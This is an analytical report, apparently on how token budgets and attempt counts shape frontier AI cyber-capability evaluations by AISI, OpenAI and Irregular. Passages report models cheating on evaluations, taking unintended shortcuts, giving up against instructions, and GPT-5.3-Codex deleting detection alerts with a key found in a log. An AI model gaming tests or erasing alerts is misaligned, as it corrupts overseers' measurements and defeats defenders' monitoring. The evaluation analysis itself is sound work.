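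More tokens do not always help on a cyber range. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models for a plateau on The Last Ones, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had plateaued were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5's low score at 100 million tokens is fairly good evidence of low capability in that setup, because its curve had stopped rising well before the budget ran out.

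The ranges also differ from real networks. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the only downside of a long, noisy attempt is the tokens it uses. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved every completed run on a range with better security controls and no deliberately planted way in, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

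### Budgets and task length

Researchers can also express the effect as the length of task a model can handle. AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. Other researchers use the 50% horizon, which is always longer for the same model.

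AISI compared horizons at two budgets in July 2026. Lyptus Research made a similar comparison for GPT-5.3-Codex, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Model and measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Horizon at smaller budget | Horizon at larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier, 80% horizon (AISI) | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
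| One recent frontier model, 80% horizon (AISI) | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% horizon (Lyptus Research) | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours |

All three horizons grew less than the budget did, but the change is still large enough to alter how a reader would describe the model. Going from two hours to 14 means going from a short exercise for a professional to most of two working days.

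The 14-hour figure is the least certain number in the table. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the tested tasks unless AISI added longer ones by July. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few timed human attempts at them. A two-hour frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's results in May, when it solved all six of those long tasks in every attempt at that budget. The two-hour estimate may describe the trend across several models, or the models may have failed more often on some shorter tasks.

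The results for GPT-5.5 on the same six tasks are easier to interpret. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of them on every attempt but failed some attempts at the sixth. In AISI's tests, removing the cap was enough for it to solve the sixth every time too.

AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens is low, but keeps it so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low cap is reasonable for tracking a trend but less so for deciding whether a model is dangerous. It also flattens the trend. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's fitted line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

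A small budget reduces success on longer tasks first. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI examined the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens and found that token use rose with the time a human would need. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary considerably around that trend. The attacks in the safety frameworks, such as breaking into a well-defended network from a high-level goal, are much closer to the long end of the scale than the short end.

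### Why extra tokens help with hacking

Part of the explanation is that a token budget allows less work than it seems to. AISI's limits count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its whole working context each time it issues a command. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, use up to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. At that rate, an agent with 2.5 million tokens gets about 39 turns and one with 50 million gets about 780. An agent with only 39 turns can fail many tasks that it is capable of solving, as would a human tester limited to 39 commands.

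The extra turns help because a computer gives an agent feedback, such as an error message or a working password, so the agent can keep searching after a mistake using what it has learned. Some of the late successes in AISI's data presumably came from attempts that first used millions of tokens on the wrong idea.

Results outside hacking support this explanation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where the agent has no tools and cannot check its answers, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback directly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. In the hacking tests, AISI told the models whether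 they had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress.

Long attempts also depend on compacting the agent's context, which McFadyen and colleagues did in their main experiments whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens. AISI and Irregular can't say exactly how much of the improvement in their joint study came from the scaffolding and how much from the models. Older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the model clearly matters. But the tests used a simple scaffold, and a better one might have raised all the scores.

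### One long attempt or several short ones

All the gains so far come from making each attempt longer. A tester could instead use the same tokens for more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside hacking. They held the total budget fixed and used pass@k to compare one long attempt with two, five or ten shorter ones.

TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks on a command line, is the closest of the five benchmarks to hacking. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 65.7% of tasks on average and ten short attempts solved 72.0%. Short attempts overtook the long one only at a total between 5 and 10 million tokens, because with smaller totals each short attempt ended before it could get far. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions need no long chain of actions, short attempts were already ahead at about 219,000 tokens.

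Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. Long attempts should have an even greater advantage in an attack with 32 dependent steps, but McFadyen and colleagues did not compare short and long attempts on the hacking tasks.

Long attempts eventually become less efficient as well. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated the quality of their solutions on chess's Elo scale. For comparison, ten times the tokens allows ten times as many independent attempts, and the best of the larger batch beats the best of the smaller one 10 times out of 11, a gain of 400 Elo points. The agents' rate of improvement rose to a peak and then declined until long attempts no longer had an advantage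 over independent ones. The agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, but by then a tester might have done at least as well by starting a new attempt.

A rule-out therefore needs attempts that are both long and repeated, but the right balance for hacking is still largely unknown.

### Where a larger budget adds little

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured budgets in dollars on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model with freely available weights, solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the $2.10 cap, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80, so it had little to gain from a larger budget. Easy tests like this can make the budget seem unimportant for the strongest models, even when it matters a great deal for them on harder tasks.

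Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on defensive work, investigating a past break-in by searching security logs. Doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Choosing the right searches mattered more than having money for more. In software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added just 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro.

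A new model doesn't always use its budget better than the last one. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer therefore can't assume that this year's model can solve every task last year's model solved, or use the older model's curve to predict the newer one's score on a particular task.

A longer attempt also gives an agent more time to find a shortcut that the designers missed. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

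### How a larger budget can carry a model over a threshold

AISI illustrates the risk with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If its developer had set an indicative threshold of 20%, the model would score far below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, one can calculate where the model crosses. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, which is log₂(25) = 4.64 doublings. The score rises by 25 points over those doublings, or about 5.4 points each. With a budget of *B* million tokens, the score in per cent is therefore

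score = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

Reaching the 20% threshold requires another 15 percentage points, or 2.8 doublings of the budget, so the model crosses it at about 14 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens, five times the original budget, would measure about 17.5% and still place the model below the threshold.

The slope in this example is reasonable, since DeepSeek v4 Flash gained about 7.4 points per doubling of its dollar budget on Cybench. The exact budget at which the model reaches 20% is less certain, because we can't tell from two measurements whether the curve between them is straight. If most of the gain came late, the model might not reach 20% until 30 or 40 million tokens.

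Random error also matters when a score is close to the threshold. On a suite of 71 tasks with five attempts each, a score of 17.5% has a standard error of between 2 and 4.5 points, depending on how similar the attempts at each task are. The tester at 10 million tokens could easily have measured 14% or 20% by chance.

The developer could also split 50 million tokens into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 72% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% from one long attempt. If the model instead always solved the same 5% of tasks and never solved the others, its score after 25 attempts would still be 5%.

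## What limits did OpenAI set when it judged models below High?

OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at every capture-the-flag task, according to its system cards from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and judged the earlier models in that series below High. OpenAI states a limit on the length of an attempt only for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could use up to ten context windows. That model scored nearly three times as high on the capture-the-flag test as GPT-5 had three months earlier.

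### The settings in each system card

OpenAI's models from 2024 were far below High. When OpenAI introduced its first cyber range with o3, it also ran the older models GPT-4o and o1 for comparison. Neither could complete either of the two scenarios, unaided or with a rough plan of attack. When OpenAI gave the models part of the solution code, o1 completed the easier scenario, which had only two machines, but the older models sometimes misread the code on the harder one. More attempts would probably not have changed the finding for models like these.

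o3 was the first model that OpenAI judged under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The table below covers OpenAI's own tests from then on. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI added in November 2025, is a public benchmark in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks, told the model only the general goal, and withheld the applications' source code.

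| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| CTF attempts and scoring | 16, pass@12 | 16, pass@12 | 16, pass@12 | 16, pass@12 | 16, pass@12 |
| CTF score | 59% (older task set) | 27% | 76% | above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench attempts and scoring | not used | not used | pass@1, attempts not stated | 3, pass@1 | 3, pass@1 |
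| CVE-Bench score | – | – | just below GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 90% |
| Range attempts and scoring | 30 or 16, pass@12 | 30, pass@12 | 16, one success is a pass | 16, one success is a pass | 16, one success is a pass |
| Range scenarios solved | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 12 of 15 |
| Step or token limit | not stated | not stated | up to 10 context windows | not stated | not stated |
| Reasoning effort | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
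| Compaction | not stated | not stated | yes | yes | yes |
| Finding | below High | below High | below High | below High | treated as High |

The framework commits OpenAI to testing models at their highest-capability settings, so reasoning effort was presumably high in all these tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI says only that it used the maximum verbosity the model had learned in training, which is higher than customers could select. Verbosity affects how much a model writes and is a separate setting from reasoning effort.

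GPT-5 also had a mode that used parallel test-time compute. OpenAI measured this mode on biology tasks, partly because the model was near the High threshold there, but reports no cyber results for it. Skipping the higher-compute mode is reasonable for a model that is far below a threshold, but OpenAI used the lower-compute mode to estimate how far below the cyber threshold GPT-5 was.

### What counted as a success

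For the CTF tasks, OpenAI reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but the meaning of "best set" is unclear. If OpenAI uses Chen and colleagues' formula, a task that the model solves in one of 16 attempts counts as 75% solved, and a task that it solves in two counts as 95% solved. If OpenAI picks the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a task solved once counts as fully solved. The choice matters little unless the model solved many tasks exactly once. "Best set" could also mean the best of several batches with different prompts or scaffolds, which would raise the score somewhat.

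OpenAI changed its range scoring twice. For o3, it ran 30 attempts at the harder scenario and 16 at the easier one, and for GPT-5 it ran 30 at every scenario. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, it ran 16 and counted one success as a pass. The number of attempts can affect the result. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, failed all 16 attempts at the easier scenario. In August, OpenAI gave it 30 attempts and it succeeded once, which OpenAI attributes to the larger number of attempts. If the true success rate is one in 30, a model will fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

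A "fail" on the range is therefore weak evidence. By the 95% bound from earlier, a model that fails sixteen times could still have a success rate of up to 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, but it may have been worse at them or Codex-Max may have been lucky once.

Testers also had to decide how to score unintended solutions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed a scenario called Leaked Token by exploiting a configuration mistake that the designers had not planned. OpenAI marked this as "partial" in November and listed it as a fail in December. GPT-5.2-Codex also completed the scenario by an unintended path, but OpenAI gave it a full pass. Without that pass, it would have passed 7 of 11 scenarios instead of 8.

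An attempt can also be short because the model stops early. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed the easier scenario in 2 of 30 attempts, while the full-sized gpt-5-thinking never did. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. If so, gpt-5-thinking's score partly reflected how soon it stopped, and raising the step limit alone would not have helped.

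When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions. Irregular then resumed the session so that the model would continue. OpenAI does not say whether its own testers did the same.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported that CTF performance had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It gave no test settings, so checking whether the two scores are comparable depends on what the models' system cards disclose.

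The tasks were probably the same. In July 2025, OpenAI removed trivial tasks from its CTF set and added recent ones, which would help explain why o3 scored 59% on the old set and GPT-5 only 27% on the new one. OpenAI mentions no further revision before November. Both figures are presumably for professional-level tasks, the only level OpenAI reported for Codex-Max. The number of attempts and the scoring rule also stayed the same.

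The length of the attempts almost certainly did not limit Codex-Max's results. It was OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says it could use up to ten windows "to ensure proper capability elicitation". This matters because hacking tools produce long logs that quickly fill a window. OpenAI says that handling long tasks better was one of the main reasons the model improved in cyber.

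Irregular's results for Codex-Max are a rough check on that explanation. Irregular had scaffolding for compaction but too little time to experiment with it extensively, so it did not fully use the feature. Irregular found the model about as capable as GPT-5, or slightly less.

| Irregular's tasks, by difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without full compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
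| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The difference of three tasks is too small to show that Codex-Max was worse. But its CTF score had nearly tripled in OpenAI's tests, and if most of that gain had been available in short attempts, it should have done clearly better in Irregular's tests. This comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of tasks differ.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that a month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction, up to 1,000 turns and "xhigh" reasoning effort. In August, the firm, then called Pattern Labs, had allowed GPT-5 only 50 turns. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 37% and 41% for Codex-Max. Irregular had also left out the easy tasks, which should have made a high score harder to reach. On tasks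 about evading detection, the average rose only from 43% to 49%. The model had changed as well as the settings, so again we can't attribute all of the improvement to the budget. The average cost per success was low, from $5.90 for vulnerability tasks to $32.80 for network attacks.

Some of the improvement came before Codex-Max, which passed all four of the range scenarios for which OpenAI could compare the models. GPT-5 had failed all four, but GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, passed two and GPT-5.1 passed one. OpenAI says Codex-Max was the first model trained for compaction, so the earlier gains must have had another cause, such as better use of tools.

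Compaction also did little on some tests outside hacking. METR tried it with Codex-Max and found no significant improvement over its usual scaffold. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found a slight overall gain, but results got worse in some settings. Compaction could still have a large effect in hacking, where long logs use up the context window faster than in most work.

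The August figure may also have been too low. XBOW sells an automated system for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that with GPT-5 the system passed 79% of an internal benchmark, up from 55% with the previous best setup, which combined Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. GPT-5 did no better than o3 in OpenAI's tests, but de Moor and Ziegler had got little benefit from o3.

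XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its system brings out hidden ability, and its benchmark is private. Still, the comparison changed the model and kept the rest of the system roughly constant, so the system alone does not explain the gain. OpenAI's August test seems to have missed an improvement that appeared when GPT-5 had specialised tools, a coordinator and several chances to examine each target.

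The rise from 27% to 76% reflects both a better model and a longer attempt, and Irregular's results suggest that much of the gain depended on the longer attempt. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running Codex-Max on the same tasks with one context window and with ten, but it has not published that comparison.

### Why 76% was still below High

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It therefore used three tests, matching the CTF tasks to the first skill, the range to the second and CVE-Bench to the third. Excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model could fall below High by missing the threshold on a single test.

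Codex-Max missed at least two of the cyber thresholds. OpenAI found its results on the CTF tasks and CVE-Bench strong, but below the level that would indicate "potentially High" capability. The cards' text includes numbers for the biology thresholds but not for the cyber thresholds. If OpenAI did not change the CTF threshold afterwards, it must have been above 76%.

A model with a high pass@12 can also be unreliable. If all the CTF tasks were equally hard, a pass@12 of 76% would mean that a single attempt succeeded only about 11% of the time. If the model instead solved 76% of the tasks every time and never solved the rest, a single attempt would succeed 76% of the time. The true average lies between these two rates. Similarly, the rise in pass@12 from 27% to 76% could reflect a rise in single-attempt success from only about 2.6% to 11%.

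OpenAI scored CVE-Bench by pass@1 because it wanted consistency, since an attacker who makes mistakes is easier to detect and cannot easily scale up. It wrote that a pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with the operations that define High. After reviewing all the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group recommended keeping Codex-Max below High, making the tests harder, and continuing work to ensure that outside testers elicited the model's capabilities well enough. Irregular had just tested the model without full compaction and concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

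The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High on the narrower ground that its performance was not consistent enough. At launch, OpenAI described the model's result as a third jump in performance, and its CTF score was the highest so far. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, with Codex-Max a close second according to VentureBeat.

More attempts would not have helped GPT-5.2-Codex on CVE-Bench, because the score is an average and more attempts do not tend to raise an average. Longer attempts, more reasoning or a better scaffold could have raised it, but OpenAI does not state how long the attempts were, how much reasoning the model could use or how good its scaffold was.

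Irregular's tests also supported the finding. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports that the model performed strongly on separate tasks but had limited ability to link them. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks, where an agent must plan, choose between branches and recover from errors.

In its December post, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The post described High in more demanding terms than OpenAI's framework does, as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework's definition does not require zero-days, and its targets need only be "reasonably hardened".

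### The precautionary finding for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls these "canary thresholds", meaning that they serve as warnings. A model that misses any of them stays below High, but passing all three does not prove that a model is High, since the cyber range lacked the active defences and clutter of a real network. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it no longer had a test result that could rule out that capability.

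The improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex varied greatly between tests. CTF performance was level, while the CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts each, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts. A model with the same underlying ability could easily gain or lose three successes if OpenAI repeated the test. If OpenAI kept its threshold constant, the cutoff for "consistent enough" was somewhere between those two scores.

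The range gave stronger evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 9 for Codex-Max and 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Four of the scenarios were new, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed two of them while the other models completed none. On the 11 older scenarios, it completed 10, one more than Codex-Max and two more than GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's account of the individual attempts is more persuasive than the totals. In one new scenario, the agent had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, reverse-engineer it and exploit the server. Earlier models could do this only when testers supplied the necessary memory addresses. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack itself. It was also the first model OpenAI saw reliably control a remote machine over an unstable connection, which takes much guessing, waiting and retrying. With a short attempt limit,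 testers could easily have missed that ability.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found a shortcut in a scenario where it had to avoid a network's detection software. It set off too many alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alerts and then retrieved the flag. OpenAI considered this realistic but unintended and removed the shortcut, after which the model failed the scenario. Removing the shortcut makes sense for measuring the intended skill, but a real attacker could use an unintended shortcut like this one.

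Irregular's results do not show a comparable jump at the point where OpenAI's finding changed. The table below gives the average success rates Irregular measured for GPT-5.3-Codex and the two earlier models it retested for comparison.

| Irregular's tasks | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
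| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories. Irregular used OpenAI's Codex program as the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex and its own harness for the earlier models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved one.

OpenAI reports a score of 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on its own cyber range, but it never fully tested the model on the four newest scenarios. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it counted these as failures because some testing suggested that GPT-5.2 Thinking was unlikely to pass, and it calls the result a lower bound. The model completed 7 of the 11 scenarios with recorded results, or 64%.

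OpenAI also treated the next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High, even though it scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and completed 11 of the 15 range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of 11 challenges on CyScenarioBench, so the clearest improvement Irregular measured in long attacks came one model after OpenAI changed its finding.

### What OpenAI said about longer attempts

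For both o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound and that "longer rollouts", among other changes, could reveal more capability. It also credited o3's better CTF results partly to the model's ability to use long attempts. So by April 2025 OpenAI knew that the length of an attempt affected results, but it did not state the limit it had set on length.

OpenAI does not repeat that general warning in the capability sections of the three Codex cards, even though those models could make much better use of long attempts. Instead, it says that fuller use of compaction could have raised Irregular's results for Codex-Max, and it attributes part of GPT-5.2-Codex's higher CTF score to compaction.

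The most direct evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that very long attempts can be productive came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks across many context windows and still find new results after 50 million or more unique tokens and tens of hours of analysis. Ten context windows, the limit for Codex-Max, would probably hold only a few million tokens. OpenAI had this evidence by February 2026, but CAISI tested a later model, so the nature of its finding doesn't show that Codex-Max would have kept improving for that long.

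### The harder set of 63 tasks

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its models solved most of the original CTF tasks so reliably that the test no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI therefore used a harder set. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it chose 63 tasks, from diverse categories, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had low solve rates "with high compute". On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, and the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, also exceeded OpenAI's High threshold.

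OpenAI does not define "high compute", and for this set it no longer states the number of attempts or the scoring rule. The 96.7% score is probably not a simple count of tasks solved at least once, since 61 of 63 would be 96.8% and 60 would be 95.2%. It could be an average over attempts or a pass@k estimate. At pass@1, it would mean near-perfect reliability, but a model that solves each task in only a quarter of its attempts could score about the same at pass@12.

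Choosing tasks on which one model did badly also exaggerates the next model's progress a little. OpenAI will have included some tasks because GPT-5.3-Codex was unlucky on them, and it would do better on those in a second run. But bad luck probably doesn't explain most of a rise to 96.7%, especially if OpenAI based the solve rates on many attempts. Unless Sol had a far larger budget, five months of model development produced a high solve rate on these tasks, which high compute had not done for GPT-5.3-Codex.

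## How did OpenAI test for its Critical cyber threshold?

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026 and found about two months later that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. It tested both models by having them attack real, well-defended software for many hours. Sol found flaws and built parts of exploits but never completed an attack, while Astra completed attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI has published how long Astra took, but not how long it ran Sol.

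### The rule-out for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI first published its finding on Sol on 26 June, in a preview of the system card, and repeated it in the full card of 9 July. The main evidence was an internal test called VulnLMP. The model gets the source code of widely used software and a harness that can run many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. It has to decide which part of the program to examine, write its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real flaw into a working attack. When OpenAI announced the model, it named two of the targets, the browsers Chromium and Firefox.

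Browsers are hard targets because they isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. To get from a malicious page to control of the machine, an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence, which is called a full chain exploit. VulnLMP therefore has stages. A crash counts only as a lead. To get past that stage, the model must produce a result that testers can reproduce, and a verifier the model doesn't control must confirm that result's effect on security.

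OpenAI reports that Sol kept up research campaigns for several days. It reproduced crashes and explained their causes, and in the strongest runs it gained some control over a program's memory or what the program did next. It got further than GPT-5.5 with one flaw, which GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But Sol did not produce a full exploit chain on its own against any of the targets.

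Since Sol broke none of the systems, OpenAI did not have to decide how many count as "many" under its first definition of Critical. OpenAI also used Sol's result to rule out Critical capability in the smaller models Terra and Luna, which had done worse on easier tests such as the CTF set. This is a sensible shortcut, but it leaves one test supporting the findings for all three models.

OpenAI calls the campaigns "multi-day" and the test-time compute "high". It does not say how many hours, tokens or runs the campaigns took, how many agents worked in parallel, or how many programs they attacked.

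How much a failed test shows depends heavily on the number of runs. If OpenAI ran three campaigns and all of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per campaign would be 63%, which rules out very little. After 20 failures the bound would be 14%. After 100 it would be 3%, which would be good evidence of a low success rate, at least for campaigns of that length. It is also unclear what should count as one attempt. If 50 agents each follow their own lead for three days and share what they find, a single failed campaign includes a lot of searching.

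OpenAI's best argument that a larger budget would not have helped is its account of why Sol failed. It says Sol searched broadly enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work, turning crashes into control of the program, and dismissing flaws that could only crash a program. If so, extra parallel agents would mostly have produced more leads that Sol couldn't judge. The argument is weaker against longer campaigns, because a model that uses much of its budget on bad leads may still get to the good ones if it has more time. OpenAI could have addressed this by reporting when Sol made progress. If the partial exploits all came on the first day and nothing came on the third, the time limit probably did not matter.

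OpenAI also says that the campaigns involved supervision and redirection, but not whether people or the harness did the redirecting. If human experts did, Sol failed even with help that the first definition of Critical excludes, which makes the case for ruling out Critical stronger than it appears.

OpenAI qualified this finding in its announcement, writing that Sol had produced no full chain "under the conditions tested". It cited the remaining uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

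### AISI's tests of Sol

VulnLMP only partly covers the second definition of Critical, a novel attack from a high-level goal, because the model starts with a piece of software rather than an organisation's network. AISI's cyber ranges are closer to such an attack. OpenAI included AISI's results for Sol in the July card but not in the June preview, so it announced the finding before publishing those results.

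| AISI's test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level CTF tasks | 85.0% (± 11.6) | 95.0% (± 9.8) |
| The Last Ones, completed | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life, reached step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The Doing Life range is about as difficult overall as The Last Ones, but it has more security, including antivirus software on every machine. Sol never finished it. On The Last Ones, seven successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and OpenAI both give two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI later reported three.

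OpenAI does not state the budget for these tests. The most likely limit for the ranges is 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, used that limit on The Last Ones, with ten attempts per model. That comparison did not include Sol, so the figure is an inference from AISI's usual practice.

The CTF scores also suggest that Sol and GPT-5.5 probably had five attempts at each of eight expert-level tasks. In the same comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, including eight at expert level, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts at each of the eight tasks make 40, and the scores of 95% and 85% correspond exactly to 38 and 34 successes out of 40. The token limit is less certain, because AISI also runs its short tasks at 50 million tokens.

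In three of its ten attempts at Doing Life, Sol got within two steps of the end. A larger budget might have let it finish if those attempts ran out of tokens rather than got stuck, but OpenAI does not report which happened. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At a similar price, an attacker could repeat all ten attempts for under $1,000.

If Sol had completed Doing Life, OpenAI's finding would probably not have changed. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it had a way in. Even with antivirus software on every machine, Doing Life is less secure than the hardened targets in OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold.

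### Astra against a browser and an operating system

For Astra, OpenAI retired VulnLMP and relied on automated benchmarks and what it calls expert-led assessments. Despite the name, the experts could not give Astra knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research. They could supervise it for safety and check its results. In most security research with AI agents, a person steers the agent away from dead ends, and OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do without that help.

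OpenAI ran Astra in the standard Codex harness at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It gave the model a goal, the target's source code and compiled versions, and common research tools such as debuggers.

In the operating-system trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, it had a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. In the browser trial, Astra had a working exploit chain after 29 hours, but experts then determined that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which it did in another 12 hours, for a total of 41.

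These times show what OpenAI would have recorded if it had stopped each trial earlier.

| Time limit per target | Browser | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | no working exploit | working exploit |
| 24 hours | no working exploit | working exploit |
| 36 hours | exploit on a version lacking some protections | working exploit |
| 48 hours | exploit on the stable release | working exploit |

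With a 24-hour limit, one trial would have succeeded and the other would have failed. The browser trial would have ended five hours before the first working exploit, perhaps with previously unknown flaws and pieces of an exploit, much like Sol's campaigns on VulnLMP. A tester who looked only at the browser trial would have concluded that Astra could not build a full exploit chain.

The 24-hour limit might not have changed the overall finding. OpenAI would still have had the operating-system exploit and Astra's high scores on automated tests, and it had already said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical. But it would have had less evidence for the definition's requirement of "many" systems. Even two systems are few, and in its own tests Irregular did not see Astra succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI says its targets *included* the browser and the operating system, so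 there may have been other trials, successful or not.

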